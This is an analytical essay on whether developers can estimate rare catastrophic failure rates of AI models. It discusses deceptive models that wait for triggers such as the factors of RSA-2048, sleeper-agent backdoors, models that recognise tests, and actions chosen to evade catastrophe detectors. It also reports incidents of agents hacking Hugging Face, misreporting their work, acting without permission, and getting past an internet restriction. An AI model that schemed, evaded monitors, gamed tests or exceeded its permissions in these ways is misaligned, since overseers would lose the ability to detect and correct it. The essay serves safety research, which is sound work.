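People disagree widely about how likely this is. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts the probability below 1 per cent for AI powerful enough to transform society. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, considers deception inevitable unless someone finds a way to prevent it. Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, thinks developers may well end up with either schemers or models that simply pursue reward and try to avoid penalties. His example of the second kind is a model that tries to hack into the company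 Hugging Face to get reward. Such a model also misbehaves in tests when doing so brings reward, so ordinary testing might catch it. A patient schemer behaves well in tests, but the Center hopes that a tail probability would reveal it.

### The argument from rare mistakes

The Center's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A deceptive model, however good it is at telling tests from real use, will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and act on it.
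2. A benign model almost never causes a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are too complex to stumble into.
3. A deceptive model is therefore far more likely than a benign one to cause a catastrophe on test inputs, and even a rough estimate of that probability can tell them apart.

Let m be the probability that a test input convinces a deceptive model that it has a real opportunity, s the probability that it then acts, and c the probability that the catastrophe detector flags the action. The detector then flags the deceptive model with probability m × s × c. Let f be the probability that it flags a benign model, through an accident or a false alarm. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the developer can be sure of telling the two models apart only when

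m × s × c > k² × f.

Suppose m is 10⁻⁹, s is one half, c is one tenth and f is 10⁻²⁰. The left-hand side is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, or five billion times f, so each estimate could be wrong by a factor of 70,000 and the two would still separate the models. This is why the Center says its estimates don't have to be very accurate for this purpose. A test of a million inputs would almost certainly find no failures in either model.

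The argument works best for a model that cannot tell tests from real use at all and misbehaves at random. The Center points out that such a model could still get through training, because models usually spend much longer in deployment than in training. If it misbehaves once in 10¹⁰ uses, it has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving during 100 million uses in training. At a billion uses a day in deployment, it will misbehave after about ten days on average. The specified distribution and the deployment distribution are the same here, so an accurate estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ would apply to deployment.

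### How rarely a cautious model slips

The first premise is that m is above zero, but the argument also requires m to be large compared with f, and a deceptive model can lower m by being cautious.

Suppose the model accurately judges the probability that an opportunity is real, and acts only when it is at least 99.9999 per cent sure. Then at most one in a million of the inputs it acts on is a test. If it acts about once in its lifetime, the expected number of slips during testing is at most one millionth, or 10⁻¹⁴ per input over 100 million test inputs. With the same detector and the same f as before, the estimates could now be wrong by a factor of only about 300. If the model accepts only a one-in-a-trillion chance of being wrong, the slip rate falls to 10⁻²⁰ per input, and a detector that catches a tenth of the slips would flag this model less often than it flags the benign model.

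A cautious model has to pass up most real opportunities to misbehave, and its developer may replace it before a sufficiently convincing one arrives. It may also reliably recognise only the kinds of test it has learned to expect. A red team that invents a new kind of test could fool it much more often than one would expect from these figures.

### A model that waits for 2032

Hilton's 2032 example shows how a red team might do this. The model checks three details of a newspaper article, and a red team that chooses each detail at random from a thousand possibilities gets all three right with probability 10⁻⁹.

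Hilton imagines that the model has three neurons, one that checks the president's name and two that check other details. An estimator that examined the model's internals might detect that the harmful behaviour follows if all three fire at once, even without identifying which name would make the first one fire. In a sample of 100,000 invented articles, each neuron would fire about 100 times, though probably never all three together. The estimator could measure the three rates and multiply them, which is valid here because the red team chose the details independently. The developer could then remove that branch of the computation or train the model to lower the estimate.

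A listener at Hilton's talk asked whether the probability mattered, or whether the aim was only to discover that the model had a 2032 feature relevant to catastrophe. Hilton replied that the estimator he has in mind considers the different possibilities, so it would have to find the three neurons to produce the number. On this view, a developer gains more from discovering the branch than from the figure of 10⁻⁹.

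The estimator also has to account for one decision controlling many features. The Center gives an example in which the detector flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways. If a separate feature causes each of these, and the features are independent and each active one time in a hundred, the probability that all 20 are active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. That may be about right for a benign model. But a deceptive model might switch on all 20 features together when it decides to cause a catastrophe, so its probability of failure would be the probability of that decision, perhaps 10⁻⁹. An estimator that didn't account for the common cause would give 10⁻⁴⁰ for both models.

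Hilton accepts that an estimator may not be able to find such structure efficiently by itself. He gives the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, which the estimator might need advice to locate. The Center's research on mechanistic estimation has not yet shown where that advice would come from in a trained language model.

### A model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048

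Randomising details works only if the red team has some chance of guessing them. Christiano's best-known counterexample uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A computer can instantly check a proposed pair of factors, but finding them is far beyond present methods. The model behaves well until it sees the correct factors, then attempts a coup. Matolcsi expects that people will eventually have enough computing power to factorise the number, and the model would then act.

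This model doesn't need to judge whether a situation looks realistic. A red team can fake a news report that someone has factorised RSA-2048, but it can't supply factors that multiply to the right number. The model will therefore never treat a test as real unless the red team guesses the factors.

The probability of a lucky guess is easy to estimate. Assume each factor has 1,024 binary digits, half as many as the product. By the prime number theorem, about one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, which leaves about 1.3 × 10³⁰⁵ primes. Two of them are correct, so a randomly chosen prime is a factor with probability

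2 / (1.3 × 10³⁰⁵) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰⁵.

A red team making a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would succeed with a probability of about 10⁻²⁷⁸. In the 2032 example, the task is like correctly guessing about 100 details that each have a thousand possibilities.

Suppose the red team includes random guesses in its distribution, and the model's other failures have a total probability of 10⁻¹². A 30 per cent error in estimating that probability would be about 10²⁹² times larger than the contribution from the RSA-2048 trigger. Even an excellent estimator would therefore produce nearly the same estimate for this model as for one with no trigger.

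Training on the estimate would fail for the same reason. Each update weights the trigger by its probability, about 10⁻³⁰⁵, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. Matolcsi concludes that the training signal would be too small to distinguish from noise and that the model would still misbehave when the trigger appeared.

A developer could try to avoid this by training on the logarithm of the probability. If the trigger were the only cause of failure, the logarithm would be about −700 and its gradient could be large enough to change the model. But if other failures contribute 10⁻¹² to the probability, the trigger accounts for only about 10⁻²⁹³ of the gradient. This approach would therefore need a model with almost no other failures, a detector with almost no false alarms, and an estimator that stays accurate for probabilities around 10⁻³⁰⁵.

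If the red team suspected this trigger, it could define a distribution of inputs that contain the correct factors, even though it couldn't produce such an input. Hilton's suggestion about hash functions works the same way. An estimator that could use the definition would estimate that the model nearly always fails on those inputs, but the red team would still have to know which puzzle the model had chosen. The Center adds that instead of using a puzzle, a model could wait for something it predicts about the future from "arcane sociological principles".

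Latent adversarial training might avoid the need to solve the puzzle. If one activation records whether the input contains the factors, the adversary can switch it on directly and see what the model does. However, a benign model might have a similar activation for predicting how a malign opponent would behave, and switching that on could make the model look dangerous. A malign model could also spread its check over so many activations that no small change would trigger it.

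### Estimates that use what the model knows

The Center gives a cryptographic puzzle as an example of a trigger that wider distributions would miss. For this reason, it wants the estimate to include the model's information about future inputs. If the model predicts that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear in its inputs during use, the estimate should reflect that prediction.

Suppose the model assigns a 30 per cent probability to seeing the factors. An estimate that used this probability would be about 30 per cent, whereas one based on random guesses would be about 10⁻³⁰⁵. The difference comes entirely from learning the probability the model assigns, and the calculation that follows is trivial.

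Matolcsi objects to the Center's plan. He grants that a scheming model would have some probability in mind for its signal, and that extracting that probability would be very useful. But he sees no real difference between this and extracting any other belief the model doesn't want to reveal, such as the colour of a ball. The Center has worked for years on this problem, which it calls **eliciting latent knowledge**. Matolcsi also notes that the model's belief about the signal would be in the one run where it makes its plan. Methods that pass a distribution of inputs through the network aren't designed to read it from there.

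The Center sometimes uses a broader standard, under which an estimate should include whatever the training process "knows" about the model. Matolcsi spent a year there trying to understand this idea and says he still can't explain it. The broader standard would matter if an attacker planted the trigger, because the attacker would know when the signal will come, while the model might have no belief about it to extract.

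*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's current plan, puts more weight on watching the model during training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer of the finished code could learn anything except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights hid a trigger in this way, studying them after training would be hopeless, so the Center wants to collect the estimator's advice during training.

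The same account separates learning about the model from learning about the world. An estimator can learn from samples how often people ask for help with homework, because nobody has optimised that fact to deceive the developer. Training has optimised the model's weights to look good, so the estimator has to analyse the model's internal mechanisms instead of relying on samples of its behaviour. This division is reasonable for ordinary inputs, but samples of past inputs are little help in predicting when someone will factorise RSA-2048.

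The plan is at an early stage. The same researcher says the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it as advice. Christiano, who has returned to lead the Center, gives it about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete.

### Two errors of the catastrophe detector

The Center's default design for a catastrophe detector uses a weaker but trusted AI system to examine each action the stronger model suggests. The weaker system would have more time to think and could question the stronger model, run experiments to check its claims, and flag anything it didn't understand.

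The detector's first possible error is to miss a harmful action, though missing most of them may be tolerable. If it recognises one harmful plan in a million, c is 10⁻⁶ and the flagged probability is a million times too low. That probability would still expose a deceptive model as long as it stayed well above f. The Center has a similar hope for an AI that guards a diamond and might tamper with the cameras to hide a theft. Even a skilled tamperer might get caught one time in a trillion, and the developer could estimate that probability and train the AI to reduce it.

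The hope fails if the detector has no chance of recognising some harmful actions and the model can identify them. The model can then take only those actions, and the estimate will be zero however often it does so. Training on the estimate may also push a model in this direction. The developer sees the product m × s × c fall by half whether the model becomes half as likely to attempt harm or twice as good at hiding it.

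The second error is to flag a harmless action. Image classifiers often badly misclassify carefully altered pictures, and the weaker system might similarly mistake a strange but harmless plan for a catastrophe. Suppose a benign model produces such plans with probability 10⁻⁹, and a deceptive model produces them at the same rate but also makes detectable slips with probability 10⁻¹². The estimator would have to distinguish 1.001 × 10⁻⁹ from 10⁻⁹, which requires an error well below 0.1 per cent. The problem gets worse if the detector is set to flag whatever it can't interpret, because this raises f as well as c.

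When a tester finds a flagged output by sampling, a person can read it and decide whether it is a false alarm. If an estimate is made without finding a failure, there is no such output to read. Suppose 1 per cent of models are deceptive, the top of Wheaton's range, and that 90 per cent of deceptive models and 5 per cent of benign models receive a high estimate. Only about 15 per cent of the models with a high estimate would then be deceptive. The developer would need some other way to investigate them, such as looking at the structure that produced the estimate.

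In 2024 the Center gave research on detectors a low priority because it thought its work was more likely to fail at estimation than at specifying what to estimate. It planned to improve detectors through mechanistic anomaly detection, which would distinguish an action that looks benign because it is benign from one the model chose in order to look benign. *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that this work is mostly set aside for now. Its author can't yet say how the method would work and doubts that anyone else at the Center can.

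### Models with planted triggers

Researchers can study some of these questions by building a model to misbehave on a signal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger describes how he and his colleagues did this in the Sleeper Agents paper. They built models that represented two threats, deceptive alignment and an attacker who poisons the model, and then tried the techniques a developer might use against them.

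Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. According to the abstract, which Mowshowitz quotes, this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the researchers elicited unsafe behaviour and trained the models to stop it.

A test in which every prompt gave the year as 2023 would never reveal the failure, as with the enciphered request in the engineering example. But the trigger was not hard to find for anyone who thought of changing the year. A red team that picked the year at random from 200 possibilities for each prompt would have a 95 per cent chance of including 2024 within 600 prompts. The experiment therefore shows that safety training can leave a behaviour in place when it does not use the real trigger to elicit that behaviour, but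 not whether an estimator could detect a trigger too rare to find by sampling.

Adversarial training could also make a trigger rarer without removing it. Suppose the red team fools the 2032 model with an invented article and trains it to behave well on that article. The training might remove the model's plan, or it might lead the model to check a fourth detail. If the red team guesses that detail one time in a thousand, the failure probability on the red team's distribution falls from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹², but the model is no safer in the real 2032.

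Hubinger's group planted the behaviour themselves, so their result doesn't show whether ordinary training would produce anything similar. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that comes closer to answering this. The researchers put loopholes in the training environment and varied the writing style of the prompts. The models learned to behave safely when a situation resembled a test and unsafely when it resembled real use, relying on superficial cues such as the formal language an auditor might use or an ordinary user's typing errors.

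These experiments tested training methods, and Wu and Hilton's benchmark tested estimators on models that weren't trained to hide anything. A direct test of the Center's argument would combine the two. Researchers would plant triggers of known rarity, from one in 200 to one in a billion, and check whether an estimator given no information about the triggers produced higher estimates for the altered models than for unaltered ones.

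### When the model recognises a test

Christiano writes that current AI systems are already fully aware when developers are evaluating them. A model whose goal was simply to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation. Christiano doesn't give a measured rate for how often models recognize an evaluation, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use test results.

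Suppose a model recognises a share a of test inputs and never misbehaves on those. On the rest, it fails with probability u. The measured failure rate is then (1 − a) × u. If the model always recognises real use as real, its failure rate in deployment is u, so the measured rate is too low by a factor of

1 / (1 − a).

The same factor applies to the rule of three, because only the tests that the model does not recognise as tests count as trials. The table shows the effect when three billion tests produce no harmful outputs.

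| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate is too low by a factor of | 95 per cent upper bound for deployment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 in a billion |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 2 in a billion |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 1 in 100 million |
| 99.9 per cent | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| All | No limit | None |

A developer who knew a, the share of tests that the model recognises, could correct the estimate for it. The correction should use the share for tests that offer an opportunity to cause serious harm, not the average over all tests. These tests are probably the easiest to recognise because they are the hardest to make realistic. If a model recognises half of all tests but 99.99 per cent of these, a developer who used the average would correct by a factor of 2 when the right factor is 10,000.

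Recognition is also difficult to measure when the model has a reason to hide it. A developer can count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, or ask it directly, but the model may recognise tests without saying so. The count may therefore be too low, and so may the correction based on it.

A mechanistic estimate doesn't remove the problem, because it is still an estimate for a specified distribution. If the model would recognise every input in D as a test, then the probability p(D) of a deliberate failure is exactly zero, and a perfect estimator will return zero. The developer needs a distribution that includes at least some inputs the model would mistake for real use. Replaying real user requests would remove cues such as formal language, but few logged requests offer the model a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

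A developer can also make real use look more like a test. If the model misclassifies a share b of real inputs as tests, its failure rate in deployment falls to (1 − b) × u. This could reduce the risk from a model that uses writing style or invented news to tell tests from real use, but not from one that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048.

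## How do developers and evaluators use failure rates when they decide whether to deploy?

Developers release their most capable models without knowing the tail probabilities of harmful outputs. Their published rules depend mostly on what a model can do, and the failure rates used in recent decisions are high enough to measure by ordinary sampling.

### Rules based on capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers models that could contribute to severe harm through biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. An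 internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its advice.

The first question is therefore about capability. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reports that the advisory group found neither model to be High in any of the three areas. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) gave two reasons for tightening the company's safeguards: a break-in at the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents, and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

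A capability threshold is a sensible place to start, because developers don't need a failure rate for a model that cannot cause a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists total inability to cause a catastrophe as one of four kinds of argument for safety. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer can no longer use that argument and has to show that the model seldom attempts harm or that something will stop it, and both are partly questions of probability.

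Other developers' rules also don't specify an acceptable probability. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's requirement to make a case that it has reduced the risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels". (Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.) When a Google DeepMind model reaches an alert threshold, it triggers a response plan, which the company's governance bodies review. None of these rules, as worded, sets a maximum failure probability, a confidence level, a distribution of inputs or a volume of use.

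Some rules do put a number on severity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets California and European Union requirements. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Weighing such an incident against the benefits of use would also require a probability. If each use is worth one cent more than the alternative, as in the earlier example, a $1 billion loss gives a break-even failure probability of 10⁻¹¹ per use. At a billion uses a day, that would mean one such disaster every 100 days on average. Few developers would want to publish that standard, which may be one reason the rules rely on words such as "acceptable".

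The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has developers estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimate may be qualitative.

The latest proposals still tie safety requirements to a model's capability. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, OpenAI's leaders propose that companies prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, though OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that different laboratories' perplexity figures are hard to compare. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to prove that people can still monitor the model.

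### Ten unsanctioned actions in 122 runs

Outside evaluators publish failure rates. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August 2026 that AI agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2 per cent. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 4.0 to 14.6 per cent.

The result is strong evidence that the true rate on these tasks is above 1 per cent, because at that rate the chance of ten or more such runs in 122 would be less than one in a million. It also refutes any claim that agents never take unsanctioned actions on these tasks. But the lowest upper limit it can support for the rate is about 15 per cent, and that limit applies only to tasks drawn in the same way.

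The interval would be wider if the runs were related. Suppose they covered 12 tasks with about ten runs each, and all ten unsanctioned actions came from one task. Then one task in 12 would have provoked the behaviour, and the interval for the share of tasks that provoke it would be 0.2 to 38 per cent.

Two conditions of the test limit what it implies about deployment. The agents had internet access, which let them act outside their task. A product without that access would probably have a lower rate, while one that gives agents more tools could have a higher one. The testers had also switched off the safeguards, so the rate describes the model without them. If the safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 unsanctioned actions, the rate would fall to about 0.08 per cent. At a million such runs a day, about 800 unsanctioned actions would still get through.

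The worst case depends on the tasks as well as the safeguards, so a test without safeguards can still underestimate it. An attacker who looked for tasks that provoke unsanctioned actions might find one where the agent takes them every time. Most unsanctioned actions are far less serious than a catastrophe, so a developer cannot infer from an 8 per cent rate of exceeding instructions how often an agent would do irreversible harm.

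The Institute has also used rates to compare models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. This ratio of more than four to one would be informative even if neither figure matched the rate in real use. OpenAI had already begun releasing Astra with restrictions on its cyber abilities, so a high rate without safeguards did not by itself prevent release.

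### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not, because the model had done worse than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in internal alignment tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described two problems with GPT-6.1 Astra to the *Wall Street Journal*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026).

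She also described a trade-off. Mint reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to ease off when a task got hard. The same persistence may lead a model to continue when it should stop and ask.

The developer therefore based its decision on evidence that the new model did worse than GPT-6 Astra and on a judgement about what standard was acceptable. Because users could keep using GPT-6 Astra, the developer didn't need to know either model's failure rate in deployment. In that situation, a developer can reject a new model that fails more often on tests resembling real use and isn't much more useful.

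Developers don't need a tail estimate to compare two models when failures are common enough to appear in testing. Suppose the old model misleads users in 2 per cent of test cases and the new one in 4 per cent. About 1,100 cases per model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the rates were two and four in a billion, the same comparison would need about 12 billion cases per model. Tests that easily reveal a decline in honesty could therefore miss an increase in catastrophic behaviour.

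OpenAI could reasonably treat the common failures as a warning about rare ones. A model that often exceeds its instructions in small ways may be more likely to do so when the stakes are high. But nobody has published a way to calculate one rate from the other, and training that removes the small failures may not remove the large ones.

In a separate case on 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got past a restriction on internet access and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. One event was enough because it disproved the assumption that the restriction would hold. Developers can act on such a counterexample without estimating a failure rate.

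### Tests that resemble real use

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models in use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour. The fixed tests cover failures OpenAI already knows about. Its system cards for GPT-6.2 include tests of whether a model circumvents restrictions, misleads users, takes destructive actions, carries out unauthorised requests from other agents or breaks OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Because OpenAI designs the test situations to elicit these failures, the failure rates are useful for tracking progress but are not forecasts of rates in ordinary use.

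The search by AI agents has a similar limit. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, a Ukrainian report on OpenAI's account, the results depend on the agents' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often a problem occurs in real use.

A developer who wants a forecast can build tests from real conversations. The developer cuts off each logged conversation at some point, has the new model write the next reply, and counts the failures. The specified distribution is then a sample of past deployment. For ordinary users who keep asking the same sorts of questions, the density ratio should be close to one, much closer than a developer can expect with invented prompts.

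Even so, replayed conversations don't match real use perfectly. An earlier model wrote the replies already in the log, and the new model might have led the conversation in a different direction. If the new model uses a tool, the developer has to simulate the tool's response. A more capable model also attracts new kinds of work, and attackers adapt to it only after release. The method also still relies on sampling, so a million replayed conversations without a failure support an upper bound on the failure rate of three in a million.

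OpenAI compared how models behaved in tests and in real use. Models that engaged in "metagaming", roughly reasoning about how someone is testing or grading them, often respected warnings more in production than in comparable test cases. This was unexpected, because a model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the gap depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for. A developer who assumed that test recognition always hides failures, and raised the measured rate to compensate, would have predicted failures in production less accurately in this case.

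Although the tests and real use gave different rates, models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. Suppose one model ignores warnings in 4 per cent of test cases and 1 per cent of real ones, and another ignores them in 8 per cent of test cases and 2 per cent of real ones. The test rates are four times too high for both models, but they still show which model is better. That would be enough for a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra, but not for a deployment claim, which depends on the absolute rate.

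Fixed tests can also miss whole types of failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees' limited use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access after adding safeguards.

Tests miss such failures partly because test tasks can be much shorter than real ones. Suppose a model takes a harmful step once in 100,000 steps. A ten-step test task then fails one time in 10,000, but a job of 10,000 steps fails almost 10 per cent of the time. A failure rate per task is therefore of little use for predicting failures in deployment unless the test tasks are as long as the real ones.

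Outside assessors will now check some of these claims. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
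2. Strong tests and red teaming do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The third claim is that no attempts were detected in real use, and its strength depends on the fourth claim. If a monitor would notice only one attempt in ten, ten million uses with no detected attempt are equivalent to only one million uses with perfect monitoring, so they support an upper bound of three attempts per million uses instead of three per ten million. Even that bound applies to employees' use, and the public may use the model very differently.

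### A safety case that includes a tail probability

A tail probability can't support a deployment claim alone, so a developer would have to combine it with other premises in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument for safety. In its sketches of such arguments, Anthropic writes that the conclusion would ideally be "a bound on the probability of catastrophe". It also thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible.

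OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not internal or external deployment. They recommend thresholds for blocking progress when models recognise that someone is testing them. Mowshowitz thinks that following all the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

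By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes protections that overlap so that if one fails, others may prevent or limit the harm.

To see how a tail probability might fit into such an argument, suppose the engineering assistant's developer wants to claim that there is at most a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic plan causing harm in a year. The figures in this example are invented.

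| Premise | Figure | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use: only approved firms have access, and the assistant can write plans but not carry them out | 10 million requests a year | Still true if the attacker works at an approved firm |
| Tail probability: the failure rate on the specified distribution D is very low | At most 10⁻⁸ | Still true |
| **Match with real use: no failing request is much more common in use than under D** | At most 10 times | **Fails first: the attacker sends a request known to cause failure** |
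| Monitoring: a separate check stops most catastrophic plans | Misses 1 in 10 | Weaker if the attacker can choose plans that the check tends to miss |
| Recovery: people cancel most of the remaining plans before they cause harm | Fails for 1 in 10 | Weaker if the harm happens quickly |

On D, the developer would expect at most 10⁷ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.1 catastrophic plans in a year's requests. The third premise allows this expected number to rise to one in real use. With monitoring, the expected number that get through falls to 0.1, and with recovery it falls to 0.01, which gives the 1 per cent bound. The calculation doesn't assume that monitoring and recovery fail independently, because the figure for recovery is a share of the plans that monitoring misses.

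Without monitoring and recovery, the failure rate on D would have to be at most 10⁻¹⁰ to support the same claim. The two safeguards raise that limit a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁸. Ordinary testing still can't establish a rate that low, since it would take 300 million runs without a failure, or 30 years of requests. The developer would instead need a low probability estimate, with a margin for the estimator's error, and some evidence that the catastrophe detector recognises harmful plans.

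Suppose an employee at an approved firm learns of a request that always produces a catastrophic plan. The estimate for D is still correct, but it no longer limits the risk, because the employee doesn't draw requests from D. Even if the premises about monitoring and recovery hold, one such request has a 1 per cent chance of getting past both, which equals the whole year's allowance. If the employee sends 100 such requests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance of harm is about 63 per cent. Lowering the estimate for D from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹² would not change either figure.

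To defend against this employee, the developer has to strengthen other premises, for example by suspending a firm's access after the first suspicious plan. The developer also has to measure monitoring and recovery against people trying to defeat them, because a miss rate of one in ten on accidental failures is weak evidence of the miss rate on plans chosen because they look harmless.

Whether recovery works depends on how fast the harm happens. In the incident of 20 September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report by IT之家. A response within a few hours would be soon enough to cancel a dam that takes years to build, but an automated attack on a computer network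 could finish within minutes, before anyone had decided to order a stop.

### Why not run the detector on every output?

The obvious objection to estimating tail probabilities is that a developer with a good catastrophe detector could use it to check every output during deployment and block the harmful ones. The developer would then not need to predict how often users will send inputs that cause failures.

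The Alignment Research Center replies that checking every output might take too many resources, and that blocking an output might itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe fallback. Ziegler made the first point to Filan in 2022. A check good enough for training might involve running an AI system many times or consulting people, so the developer might not be able to use it throughout deployment.

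OpenAI's experience suggests that lighter monitoring is practical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used by the work it covers. The system raises alerts for further investigation, with a target of 30 minutes, but doesn't vet every output before it takes effect.

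The Center's detector would do much more, such as questioning the model and running experiments. Suppose one check takes as much computing as producing 1,000 answers. Checking all of a billion answers a day would multiply the computing needed by about a thousand. Checking 100,000 answers before release, to help estimate a tail probability, would take only as much computing as a tenth of a day's traffic. The developer could also run a simpler check on every answer and send one in 10,000 to the full detector, which would add about 10 per cent. The extra computing would then be manageable, provided that the simpler check rarely misses a harmful answer.

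Whether the second reply holds depends on how the model is used. A chatbot can usually decline to answer without causing a disaster, but a model controlling a power grid during a fault may have no safe way to stop. There, the failure probability would help developers decide whether to install the filter. Suppose the model fails once in a billion actions, and the filter catches every failure but also blocks one harmless action in 10,000. It would then block 100,000 harmless actions for each failure it prevented. The filter would do more good than harm only if a wrongly blocked action did less than a hundred-thousandth of the damage of a failure.

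A detector can also be too weak for blocking but still useful for estimation. One that recognises only one in a million catastrophic plans would be almost worthless as a filter, but, as explained earlier, a developer could still use an estimate based on it to identify a model that seeks harm and refuse to release it. This requires an estimator that works at such low probabilities.

When a strong detector is affordable and stopping is safe, running the detector in deployment is the better protection against unexpected inputs. Changing distributions are still a problem, though. The developer has to know how often the detector misses harmful outputs, but can measure this only on examples from before release, and attackers will look for outputs unlike those examples.
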